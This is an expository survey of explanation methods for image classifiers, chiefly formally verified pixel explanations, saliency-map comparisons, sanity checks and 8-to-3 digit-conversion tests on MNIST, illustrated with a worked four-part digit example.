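If the free pixels could take any value, someone could draw most of another digit with them, so a guarantee would have to fix a large part of the image. Most methods for neural networks therefore let each free pixel change by at most ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, consider such a limit necessary for meaningful explanations of complex models.

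The choice of ε can change the explanation completely. In the four-part digit, the margin starts at 4. Weakening the left arcs by ε lowers it by 5ε, and so does strengthening the extra stroke by ε.

| Allowed change ε | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | the empty set | none |
| 0.5 | {left arcs}; {extra stroke} | {left arcs, extra stroke} |
| 1 | {left arcs, extra stroke} | {left arcs}; {extra stroke} |

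At ε = 0.3, the two changes together lower the margin by 3, so the classifier still outputs 8 and neither part needs to be held fixed. At ε = 0.5, each change lowers the margin by 2.5 and the two together lower it by 5, so holding either part fixed is enough to keep the 8. A guarantee for a small ε covers faint noise but not a new stroke at full brightness.

### Building the set one pixel at a time

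VeriX, a method that Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett published in 2023, uses a verifier to build an abductive explanation. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a range of inputs and tries to prove that the label is the same throughout the range. VeriX starts with every pixel fixed, then frees the first one and runs the verifier. If the proof succeeds, the pixel stays free; otherwise, VeriX fixes it again permanently. It repeats this for each remaining pixel, while the pixels it has already freed can still vary. The pixels that are fixed at the end are the explanation.

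*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a simple kind of proof with a small network with three inputs. The second and third inputs are fixed at 1, and the first can be anything from 0 to 1. A hidden neuron with weights of 2, 2 and 1 then has a value between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges forward through the network gives a logit between 15 and 22 for one class and between 46 and 55 for the other. The second range is entirely above the first, so the network picks the second class whatever the first input is.

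These ranges are often wider than the values the network can really reach, so an overlap proves nothing. The verifier then picks a ReLU and treats negative and positive inputs to it as two separate cases, each with narrower ranges. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU, so in practice the verifier stops at a time limit.

The explanation depends on the order in which the method tries the pixels. In the four-part digit with ε = 0.5, suppose it tries the left arcs first. It can safely free the left arcs, the right arcs and the bar together, but not the extra stroke as well, so the explanation is {extra stroke}. If it tries the extra stroke first, the explanation is {left arcs}. The same image, network and ε can therefore produce a mask that marks an empty spot or one that marks ink.

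Both of these masks are minimal, but a minimal mask is not necessarily the smallest possible. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) give an example in which fixing two features guarantees the label and fixing either one alone does not, although fixing a third feature alone would. They also point out that choosing a good order in which to consider the pixels is circular, because the pixels that matter least should come first, but finding out which pixels matter is the purpose of the explanation.

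De Palma and colleagues measured the effect of the pixel order on MNIST. For a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons and ε = 0.1, explanations averaged 91 pixels with VeriX's order and 72 with that of its successor, VeriX+. VeriX+ ranks each pixel by how low the predicted class's logit could fall if only that pixel changed. De Palma and colleagues instead use how low the margin over the closest rival class could fall, which they argue is closer to what the verifier has to prove. The argument is sensible, but the MNIST results barely support it. The better of their two versions gave slightly smaller explanations than VeriX+ on the smallest network (71 pixels) and slightly larger ones on the other three.

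### Faster proofs

An MNIST image needs up to 784 verifier runs, each of which may be slow. Three recent methods reduce this computation in different ways.

Bassan and colleagues shrink the network by merging neurons that behave alike over the allowed range of inputs, and they widen the output ranges to cover the error this introduces. If a set of pixels guarantees the label in the smaller network, it also does so in the original. If the proof fails, the method runs the original network on the input that broke the proof. If the label changes there too, the pixel being tested must stay fixed. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It produces the same explanation as the standard procedure, and on MNIST it took 122 seconds per image instead of 208.

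FaVeX, the method of De Palma and colleagues, keeps the full network but makes fewer verifier runs, each needing less computation. It first tries to free pixels in large batches, halving a batch whenever the proof fails, and switches to single pixels once a proof fails for a batch of one. It can also reuse the cases into which the verifier split the previous problem. When looking for an image with a different label, it starts from the image that has come closest to one so far and varies only the newly freed pixels. On the smallest network, this last step accounts for most of the gain over batches alone.

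FAME frees many pixels at once without needing an order. Pixels that are safe to free one at a time may not be safe to free together, like the left arcs and the extra stroke at ε = 0.5. For each rival class, FAME therefore computes a linear upper bound on how far the rival's logit could get ahead of the predicted class's. It calculates the most each pixel could add to that bound, and the original image sets a limit on the total for each rival. FAME can free any group of pixels whose total stays within every limit. In the four-part example, the limit is 4 and the left arcs and extra stroke could add 2.5 each, so FAME can free only one of them. It adds pixels greedily, recomputes tighter bounds, and repeats until it can free no more.

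The table gives average results on MNIST. Only the two results in each row are comparable, because the networks, computers and allowed changes differ between studies.

| Study and network | Earlier method | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues, 100-second limit | 409 pixels | 204 pixels |
| De Palma and colleagues, two layers of 10 neurons | 71 pixels, 183 s | 71 pixels, 21 s |
| De Palma and colleagues, two layers of 50 neurons | 83 pixels, 243 s | 83 pixels, 48 s |
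| Boumazouza and colleagues, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s |

The earlier method is one-by-one deletion in the first three rows and VeriX+ in the last two. FAME's sets are minimal only with respect to its approximate bounds. A final run of VeriX+ cut the convolutional network's average from 122 to 114 pixels but raised the time to 34 seconds. FAME's sets were also sometimes larger than those from VeriX+, averaging 333 features compared with 313 on a fully connected network for traffic signs.

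A weak verifier can also make an explanation large. De Palma and colleagues tested a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs on three digits, with ε = 0.25 and a limit of 60 seconds per proof. The standard procedure took about four hours per image and fixed 452 pixels on average. The verifier ran out of time on every one of these pixels without finding a label change, so the procedure kept them all in the explanation.

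Their remedy is to report these pixels separately. When the verifier cannot decide about a pixel, the method marks it as unknown but lets it keep varying in later tests, which makes it easier to find images with a different label. With this change, the explanations averaged 457 pixels and took about 74 minutes. Of those pixels, 207 led to a confirmed change of label and 249 were unknown. The confirmed pixels are more informative, though each changes the label only in combination with other pixels that are free to vary.

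An explanation that covers more than half of an MNIST image must include blank pixels. Sampling can find smaller sets quickly, but they usually fail the formal test. Bassan and colleagues checked two sampling-based methods on MNIST, Anchors and SIS (sufficient input subsets), and found that 25 percent of the sets from Anchors and 22 percent from SIS guaranteed the label. Anchors took about half a second per image, but SIS took 323 seconds, longer than the proofs.

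### A guarantee against a named foil

None of these methods lets the user choose the foil. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) that the choice matters for safety, because confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h sign is much worse than confusing it with a no-passing sign. Their method, ViTaX (Verified and Targeted Explanations), takes a foil t along with an image labelled y.

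It first ranks the pixels by the size of the gradient of the foil's logit, |∂fₜ/∂xᵢ|. It then looks for the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all change by up to ε without letting the foil catch up. If A is the set of pixels allowed to change, the condition is

lowest possible logit of y > highest possible logit of t.

Freeing more pixels can only widen the range of possible outputs. If freeing the top 100 pixels is unsafe, freeing the top 200 is too, so a binary search can find the limit in about ten runs of the verifier. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, because the lowest logit for the predicted class and the highest logit for another class may not occur on the same input. In the four-part digit, removing the middle bar lowers both logits by 1 and leaves the margin at 4. But the condition compares the lowest logit for 8, which is 5, with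 the highest for 3, which is 2, and the difference is only 3.

ViTaX marks pixels that may vary while the others stay fixed, whereas VeriX marks pixels that must stay fixed while the others vary. ViTaX guarantees that even if the marked pixels change by ε, the score for 3 will not exceed the score for 8. It does not identify a change that would produce a 3. Another digit could still score highest, because the condition used in the experiments compares only the fact (8) and the foil (3).

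Wang and colleagues tested the methods on 100 correctly classified MNIST images, using a fully connected network.

| Method | Fidelity | Label resists foil | Pixels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTaX | 0.56 | 0.97 | 121 | 11.9 |
| VeriX | 0.16 | 0.99 | 472 | 699.9 |
| LIME, adapted | 0.09 | 0.93 | 44 | 3.4 |
| Anchors, adapted | 0.11 | 0.94 | 42 | 4.1 |
| Targeted adversarial search | 0.52 | 0.97 | 514 | 0.01 |

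The fidelity test changed the marked pixels by ε in the direction that most favoured the foil. The score is the rise in the foil's logit relative to the fact's original logit, minus a penalty for any other class that scores above the foil. This score favours ViTaX, which chooses pixels for their effect on the foil, over VeriX, which doesn't use the foil. A simple adversarial search that also aims at the foil, but proves nothing, scored almost as well as ViTaX, so the comparison is stronger evidence for aiming at the foil than for adding a proof.

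The third column gives how often the label did not become the foil when the marked pixels were kept fixed and the rest were replaced with pixels from images of the foil. Every method scored at least 0.93, so the test barely separates them.

The pixel counts can't be compared directly. VeriX's 472 and adapted LIME's 44 are pixels to hold fixed, so a smaller set is a stronger result, while ViTaX's 121 are pixels that can safely change, so a larger set is a stronger guarantee. Wang and colleagues call their sets minimal and treat small size as an advantage, but their theorem describes the set as the largest safe prefix of the ranking. They also don't state the ε used for the table, although set size depends heavily on it. For a small convolutional network, the average fell from 476 pixels at ε ≈ 0.10 to 238 at ε ≈ 0.22.

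The ViTaX paper prefers small sets because the ranking should put the most dangerous pixels first, so if only a short prefix is safe, the danger lies in a few pixels. This depends on the quality of the ranking, and ViTaX ranks pixels by the gradient of the foil's logit rather than the gradient of the margin. In the four-part digit, the weights for 3 put the right arcs first. With ε = 1, changing the right arcs is safe, but changing the left arcs or the extra stroke as well is not, so ViTaX would return the right arcs alone. Yet removing the right arcs makes the 8 safer, and the parts that could turn it into a 3 are left out. Ranking by the margin would put those parts first, and no prefix would then be safe.

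A less precise verifier also produces smaller safe sets, because it can prove less. On a smaller MNIST network, an exact verifier found safe sets of 130 pixels on average in 31 seconds, while an approximate one found sets of 111 in 2 seconds.

The sizes are more useful for comparing foils on the same network. For images of an 8, the safe set averaged 10.8 percent of the pixels (about 85) with 3 as the foil and 18.9 percent with 4 as the foil. This fits the idea that an 8 is closer to a 3 than to a 4. In the pictures of a 3 with 8 as the foil, the mask narrows as ε grows to the gaps on the left side, where extra ink would complete an 8.

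### Sufficient, necessary and complete pixels

A proof over every permitted image is one way to make "enough" precise. Another comes from the theory of causation. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies a definition of explanation that Halpern developed earlier. That definition starts from the idea that an outcome would not have happened without its cause, but it also covers cases with more than one cause. If two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest and either match would be enough to burn it, neither match passes the simple test, because the forest would have burned without it. The two matches together do pass, and they count as the cause.

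An explanation must also be enough for the outcome in every context, meaning every situation that the person asking considers possible. It must contain nothing superfluous, and it must include part of a cause in every context where both the explanation and the outcome hold. Chockler and Halpern prove that this last requirement follows automatically if the variables do not affect one another and a few other conditions hold. In their model, pixels do not affect one another, since covering one doesn't alter its neighbours.

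*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines three kinds of pixel set by what happens to the label when pixels are replaced with a masking value, such as black. A set is sufficient if the label stays the same when all other pixels are masked, necessary if masking only that set changes the label, and complete if it meets both conditions. All three kinds of set must also be minimal.

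In the four-part digit with a black mask, the left arcs are sufficient, necessary and therefore complete. They remain sufficient whichever other parts the program masks, because black masking never adds the extra stroke. Kelly and Chockler prove that sufficient sets match abductive explanations if the contexts include every possible image. Some of those images contain the extra stroke, so the explanation must also include the blank area where that stroke would go. The choice of contexts accounts for the difference between a pertinent positive and an abductive explanation. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow a second image as the mask, which could add strokes, but their experiments used a constant value.

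Pixels that are sufficient for a label in one context may not be sufficient in another. In one photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for the network to choose the label "ladybug" when everything else was masked. Restoring at most 20 of the masked pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt, even though the network labelled the whole photograph "ladybug".

Finding exact sets is intractable in general, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them. Their program, ReX, ranks pixels by an estimate of their causal responsibility for the label. It then works down the ranking, adding each pixel to a masked image and removing it from a copy of the original. It stops when the masked image has the original label with enough confidence and the copy has lost it. This requires no access to the network's internals and took about six seconds per photograph on a ResNet50. But it tests only the combinations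 along one ranking. The definitions are as rigorous as those of abductive explanations, but ReX does not prove that the sets it returns are minimal or hold in every context.

On photographs, the sufficient sets from ReX averaged about 4 percent of the image, compared with 14 percent when the program used LIME's ranking. The classifier may give these small sets the same label with very little confidence. For a photograph of a washbasin, its confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04. Matching the original confidence took about 53 percent of the image on average.

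The label the network gives after a complete set is removed serves as a foil, so the user does not have to name one. When Kelly and Chockler removed the muzzle and nearby pixels from a photograph of a colobus monkey, the network labelled it a guenon, another monkey. It labelled the remaining pixels of the washbasin image "toilet seat".

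## What does placing the masks side by side show?

Papers that introduce an explanation method often print its masks next to those of older methods. On MNIST, these figures are harder to judge than they look, because the masks in one row may be made to answer different questions about the digit, and some explain different classifiers.

### Strokes, gaps and segments

Dhurandhar and colleagues compare CEM with LRP and LIME on a series of digits. Each row shows a digit, its pertinent positive in cyan, its pertinent negative in pink, and the LRP and LIME maps. In the LRP panels, green means neutral, red and yellow mean support, and blue means opposition. In the LIME panels, red means support and white means neutral.

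The pink marks have no counterpart in the other panels. They include the short bar that would turn a 3 into a 5 and a horizontal line that would turn a 4 into a 9. Dhurandhar and colleagues stress that neither LRP nor LIME marks these places. LRP could not have marked them, because it gives black pixels a score of zero. The figure therefore confirms that CEM covers missing strokes, but it helps little in deciding which method best explains the strokes that are there.

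CEM and LRP mostly agree on those strokes. LRP marked very few pixels as negative, and Dhurandhar and colleagues discuss two examples. One is a small curve at the upper left of a 4, which CEM also left out of its pertinent positive. The other is a part of a 3 that, in their view, must obviously be removed before the 3 looks clear. They are judging by what a 3 looks like, and they do not report erasing those pixels to see whether the score for 3 rose.

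LIME marked most of the ink as support. Dhurandhar and colleagues attribute this to LIME's superpixels, since every pixel in a segment gets the same score. The LIME colour key also has no colour for opposition, so the mask could not show that a segment counted against the label.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also asked experts to judge the explanations for 45 company invoices. The experts accepted 90.3 percent of CEM's pertinent positives, 88.2 percent of LRP's supporting features and 86.6 percent of LIME's, so the gap between CEM and LRP is about one invoice.

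Blank pixels are also prominent in a comparison by Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*. Their method, DFAX, scores each pixel by comparing two groups of images. For an image labelled 8, the score of pixel i is

(density of xᵢ among images labelled 8) − (density of xᵢ among all other images).

A black pixel scores high if it is usually black in 8s but often has ink in other digits. The figure marks the 100 highest-scoring pixels of each image, with those on the digit in coral and those on the background in light blue. DFAX's blue pixels include the hollow of a 0, the space beside a 1, and the region to the left of a 3, where an 8 would have ink. Its coral pixels leave gaps in the strokes.

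The other panels look worse. DLIME, a version of LIME that fits its linear model to real training images, mostly marked the outermost pixels. GroupSHAP, which scores groups of pixels, produced a faint outline of the digit among pixels that looked almost random. Li and Ting call the maps from a third rival method, GPFI, uninformative and describe their own as highly intuitive.

The DFAX maps match what most people would say about digits, but DFAX uses only a dataset and the classifier's labels, and never tests the classifier on an altered image. Li and Ting count this as an advantage, and note that with the true labels DFAX would describe the classes independently of any classifier. Their MNIST classifier was 99 percent accurate, so its labels were nearly the same as the true ones, and any other accurate classifier would get nearly the same map. So the blank area beside the 3 is a good account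 of how 3s differ from other digits, but this network may or may not depend on it.

### Different models and different hypotheses

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, come closest to the question "why 8 rather than 3?", because they used only 3s and 8s. Their method trains two networks together. The first gives each pixel a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the program replaces the pixel with

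mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)sᵢ,

where sᵢ is a value drawn at random from those the pixel takes in the dataset. The second network classifies the result. Training penalises both wrong labels and large masks. Since sᵢ may contain ink, keeping a blank pixel blank can help the classifier, so the mask can include blanks.

Ellinson and colleagues' figure outlines the four patches of 3 by 3 pixels that each method selects as most important on each digit. It compares Hide&Seek with SHAP, LIME, and two other methods that train a selector and a classifier, INVASE and REAL-x. Only Hide&Seek and REAL-x consistently marked the left arcs, whose presence distinguishes an 8 from a 3. They conclude that LIME failed to find the important patches, and that INVASE and SHAP adapted less to each drawing.

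The left arcs also favour the 8 in the four-part example, so this is the expected answer. However, the five methods explained five different models. SHAP explained a set of decision trees, LIME explained a separate neural network, and the other three explained their own classifiers. All were at least 99.1 percent accurate, but they may have used different pixels. If the trees relied on something other than the left arcs, SHAP's patches could be the correct ones.

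INVASE also has a problem that a picture would not reveal. It sets unselected pixels to zero, and the classifier can learn to get information from the pattern of zeros. In tests on artificial data, INVASE marked a feature known to be decisive only about 51 percent of the time, while Hide&Seek's median was 100 percent.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) compared five methods on a single network and classified them by the hypothesis of "no importance" that each tests. For a gradient, a pixel is unimportant if changing it slightly leaves the output the same. For SHAP, a pixel is unimportant if fixing it at its value leaves the average output the same while other pixels vary.

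The figure from Raskutti and colleagues shows ten images of the digit 0, the five that the network classified most confidently and the five with the lowest probability for 0. On the confident images, the gradient and gradient-times-input maps are almost blank, which they attribute to saturation. If the maps were computed from the probability, the softmax factor p(1 − p) would be enough to make them almost blank, and maps computed from the logit might not be. Integrated gradients, which was designed to handle saturation, still produced a pattern on these images.

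SHAP's maps were diffuse. MinSHAP, which takes a pixel's smallest contribution rather than its average, produced a clearer pattern around the digit. The two methods can give different results without either being wrong. For the earlier function min(3, 1), SHAP gives each input ½, while MinSHAP gives both zero because neither input adds anything when it is added first.

Some of the differences may instead come from limited computation. The SHAP maps used 7,300 subsets of pixels, the MinSHAP maps used 40 orderings, and integrated gradients used ten steps, fewer than its inventors usually needed. Raskutti and colleagues say that both Shapley methods might give clearer maps with more subsets.

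### What the display can create or hide

One set of scores can produce several different pictures. The table starts from the contrastive map of the invented 8 against the 3.

| Display | Right arcs | Left arcs | Middle bar | Extra stroke (blank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | −1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute values | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Standardised | −0.85 | 1.71 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
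| All ink as one segment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Taking absolute values makes the right arcs look like weak support. Stretching the scores gives the right arcs the colour for "nothing" and makes the irrelevant bar look faintly important. Standardising, which Raskutti and colleagues used to put their panels on a common scale, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Here it makes the bar and the blank negative, so on a two-colour scale they would look like evidence against the 8. The last row treats the ink as a single LIME segment, which hides the fact that the right arcs count against the 8.

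Rescaling each image separately also hides how strong the scores are. The map (−0.1, 0.5, 0, 0) would look the same as (−1, 5, 0, 0). A few extreme pixels can also make everything else fade into the neutral colour. Raskutti and colleagues therefore capped their scores at four standard deviations from the mean, so all pixels beyond that limit look alike.

Thresholds also affect the comparison. A typical MNIST digit has about 160 pixels with ink, so a 100-pixel mask could consist entirely of ink. A thin 1 may have fewer than 100, in which case any method's mask would include some background. The four patches in the *Hide&Seek* figure cover at most 36 pixels, and choosing them by their combined scores favours clusters over scattered pixels. This may have put LIME at a disadvantage.

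The colour keys also conflict. A reader who applied the LRP key to the light blue in the DFAX figure would conclude that the hollow of a 0 is evidence against its being a 0.

### Why a mask that traces the digit is weak evidence

In MNIST, only the strokes have nonzero input values, so gradient times input leaves the background blank whatever the network has learned. A mask can therefore follow the strokes and look right even if the network is untrained. In the four-part example, random weights would still give the missing stroke a score of zero and would almost certainly give the visible parts nonzero scores.

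In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no classifier or training data, yet its output on photographs closely resembled some of the maps. When they multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image dominated the result, especially for sparse images like MNIST digits.

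Gradient maps can show outlines even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random filter of 3 by 3 pixels, followed by a ReLU and a sum over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the gradient map traces edges even though the network is untrained.

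### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the new maps with the original. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them. This network can get over 95 percent of the shuffled labels right by memorising them, but on test images it does no better than guessing. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, they cannot explain how images relate to those labels.

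The tests covered two MNIST networks, a convolutional one with 99.2 percent accuracy and a fully connected one with 98.7 percent, as well as an ImageNet network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were random. In the label test, its map for a handwritten 0 still showed support across most of the digit.

The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input kept the shape of the digit, and the pixels' ranking by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs changed, and the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the maps of the network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate explanations. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) treats the same figure, which shows the digit 0, as evidence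 that many methods give sensible-looking maps for a network whose predictions are no better than chance.

Losing the signs is especially serious for a contrastive map, because two maps could have nearly identical absolute scores even if each stroke that favoured the 8 in one map favoured the 3 in the other.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the label test on MNIST with two variants of integrated gradients. Maps multiplied by the input still reflected the digit, while maps without the multiplication looked random. This suggests that the digit's shape came from the image, not the network.

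### Disputes over the tests

The first dispute was about an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. In their reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that for integrated gradients on MNIST, the similarity came from ignoring signs and counting black pixels.

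Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black reference they score zero for every network. Suppose a fraction q of the pixels score zero in both maps and the rest have unrelated positive scores. For a large image, the rank correlation is then about

3q / (3q + (1 − q)²),

which is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80 percent are. Two maps with nothing in common except the background therefore look almost identical by this measure.

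Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits using only the pixels with ink. The correlation between absolute scores dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Multiplying a digit by each of two unrelated random vectors gave two results with almost the same correlation, 0.424, so the remaining correlation came from the digit itself. When they displayed positive and negative scores separately, parts of an 8 switched sign as the weights changed. The sum of the scores also kept shrinking, which was hidden in the original pictures because each map had been rescaled. Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the test had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy.

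In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute the similarity between the maps of trained and random networks to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map should highlight it, and a random network's map may well do the same. We can therefore learn little about the method from similar maps.

To separate the two, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits and left others unchanged. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99 percent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps looked different from a random network's. Plain gradients did the same. This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But the maps only had to locate a whole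 object, which is much easier than finding the strokes that separate an 8 from a 3.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank methods. Many studies compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which depends on how the scores in corresponding patches vary together. A map of pure noise has no such relationship with any other map, so it does very well on the tests even though it explains nothing. Gradient maps are often noisy, and Binder and colleagues argue that the noise accounts for some of their success.

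They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar when only the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers still process the image as before. If those lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so the pixel should score zero both before and after. In their experiments with photographs, LRP maps still left out a lake surface and grass after they randomised the upper layers of a network. They agree that a map should depend on the network's weights, but think a method can fail the test for other reasons.

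### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both tests. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, includes the label test among its measures of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the weight test to support its claim that the highlighted regions are what its model sees. Sarpong and Commey consider the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests that passing may not always be necessary, since it is unclear how much a faithful map should change when only some layers are random.

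The result can also depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an ImageNet network. For one LRP-based method, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00, which suggests no change, but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism of it.

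*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a similar conflict in a medical image classifier. After full randomisation, the model's built-in explanation map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means the same pattern. But the top tenth of patches in each map had an overlap of 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity almost automatically, much as MNIST maps with a shared black background have a high rank correlation.

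*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies networks for weather forecasting, compares the trained network's map with those of five randomised networks, and compares every map with the input. The same controls could be used for digits. If a trained network's map resembles the digit no more than a randomised network's map does, the resemblance is not evidence of what the network learned.

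## Does erasing the marked pixels turn one digit into another?

The randomisation tests check whether a map depends on what the network has learned, but not whether the strokes it marks are the ones that make the network prefer an 8 to a 3. Researchers can test this more directly by erasing those strokes and seeing whether the network's output shifts towards 3. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced this digit-conversion test with DeepLIFT in 2017, and other researchers have since repeated it with their own methods.

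### How the test works

The test takes a digit of one class, such as 8, and a target class, such as 3. The method under test gives each pixel i a score S for both classes, and a program computes the difference

Dᵢ = Sᵢ(8) − Sᵢ(3).

The program then sets pixels to black, starting with the highest Dᵢ. It stops when it has erased 157 pixels (20 percent of the image) or has run out of pixels with a positive Dᵢ. The result is how far the log-odds of 8 over 3 have fallen.

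In the four-part example, the differences are (−1, 5, 0, 0), so the program erases only the left arcs. This lowers the margin by 5, from 4 to −1, and changes the label to 3. The table shows the results of two other ways of choosing the parts when the limit is three parts.

| How the parts are chosen | Parts erased | Margin afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive differences between 8 and 3 | Left arcs | −1 | 5 |
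| Positive scores for 8 alone | Right arcs, left arcs, bar | 0 | 4 |
| Largest absolute differences | Left arcs, right arcs | 0 | 4 |

Both alternatives erase the right arcs, which favour the 3, and so undo part of the conversion.

For a linear classifier, a contrastive map with a black reference always picks the best pixels to erase, because each pixel's score equals the amount by which erasing it lowers the margin. The test therefore favors methods that measure contributions relative to black, and it can distinguish between those methods only where the network is not linear.

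The limit of 157 pixels is also loose, since it covers nearly all the ink in a typical digit. The requirement of a positive difference, rather than the limit, often stops the program from erasing the whole digit.

### The results for DeepLIFT and SHAP

Shrikumar and colleagues compared DeepLIFT, using its RevealCancel rule, with guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients on digit conversions that included 8 to 3 and 8 to 6. They used a convolutional network with 99.2 percent accuracy and 1,000 test images of each original class.

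DeepLIFT produced the largest changes in log-odds. Integrated gradients performed about the same with five steps as with ten, and about the same as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation, the problem integrated gradients was designed to solve, is uncommon on MNIST. If so, DeepLIFT probably did better because of strokes that the network needs in combination, since integrated gradients can assign all the credit for a pair of inputs to the smaller one. Saturation is also somewhat less likely to explain the almost blank gradient maps of confident 0s in the previous section, although those came from a different network.

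Guided backpropagation did badly, perhaps because it discards negative signals, as Shrikumar and colleagues suggest. In the four-part example, setting negative scores to zero leaves (2, 3, 1, 0) for the 8 and (3, 0, 1, 0) for the 3. The difference for the left arcs falls from 5 to 3, because the map no longer shows that they count against the 3. The left arcs still rank first among the four parts, but among hundreds of pixels such an error can change the ranking.

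The example image in their figure was the 8 on which gradient times input or integrated gradients achieved its largest change towards a 6, so they did not pick it to make DeepLIFT look better.

Lundberg and Lee repeated the conversion from 8 to 3 with the same network, again erasing 20 percent of the pixels. They compared the original DeepLIFT, a newer version that comes closer to Shapley values, Kernel SHAP and LIME. To help LIME, they let it score single pixels instead of patches, and they gave both LIME and Kernel SHAP 50,000 samples. They concluded that methods closer to Shapley values do better.

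This is weak evidence, because the comparison used only 20 images. Also, both versions of DeepLIFT explained the logits, adjusted for the average over classes, while SHAP and LIME explained the network's final output. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from the quantity each one explained rather than from how it divided that quantity among the pixels.

### Taking absolute values

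In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) used a classifier trained only on 3s and 8s, with 99.85 percent accuracy. In 100 test images, they erased the 10 percent of pixels that each explanation method ranked highest. Their own method, also called CXPlain, trains a second network to predict how much the classifier's error rises when each input is missing. The better of its two versions did about as well as Deep SHAP, while plain gradients and integrated gradients did relatively poorly.

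However, Schwab and Karlen took the absolute value of every score before ranking the pixels, to put all the methods on the same scale. This can lead the program to erase ink that favours the 3, as in the last row of the table above. The step doesn't affect CXPlain, because its scores are positive shares of a total. CXPlain also learns from the effects of removing inputs, which is close to what the test measures. The poor result for integrated gradients may therefore be due more to the ranking than to the method.

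*DeepCSHAP* (Eilers and Jiang, 2024) compares maps with and without signs more directly. It studies networks that compute with complex numbers. The gradients in these networks are also complex, so Eilers and Jiang had to convert them to one real number per pixel. They either took the gradient's magnitude, which is never negative, or added its real and imaginary parts, which keeps a sign.

In the conversion from 8 to 3, the magnitudes did very poorly for every gradient method except guided backpropagation. The signed versions of gradient times input and integrated gradients came close to the best method, a complex version of Deep SHAP. The classifier was 88 percent accurate, which is low for MNIST, but all the methods explained the same network.

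Ranking the maps by appearance would have given a different order from the erasure test. Eilers and Jiang found most of the maps very blurry, and only two focused on the digit itself. One was from their own method, and the other was the magnitude of gradient times input, which did poorly when they erased the pixels it marked.

### How much do the averages differ?

Srinivas and Fleuret report numerical results for converting 8 to 3, using a larger convolutional network. Their method, FullGrad, adds the gradient times the input to maps of how much each layer's bias terms contribute to the output. It normally takes absolute values, but they also tried it without that step.

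| Method | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 1.41 ± 8.21 |
| Gradient | 11.92 ± 17.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 ± 20.11 |
| FullGrad | 8.26 ± 21.44 |
| FullGrad without absolute values | 12.93 ± 18.20 |

The paper does not state how many images were used or what the ± figures mean. The figures are most likely standard deviations across images, which would mean the results varied enormously from one 8 to the next. If the changes followed a bell curve, even the best method would have moved about a quarter of the images away from the 3. The distribution could instead be lopsided, with a few very large changes pulling up the average.

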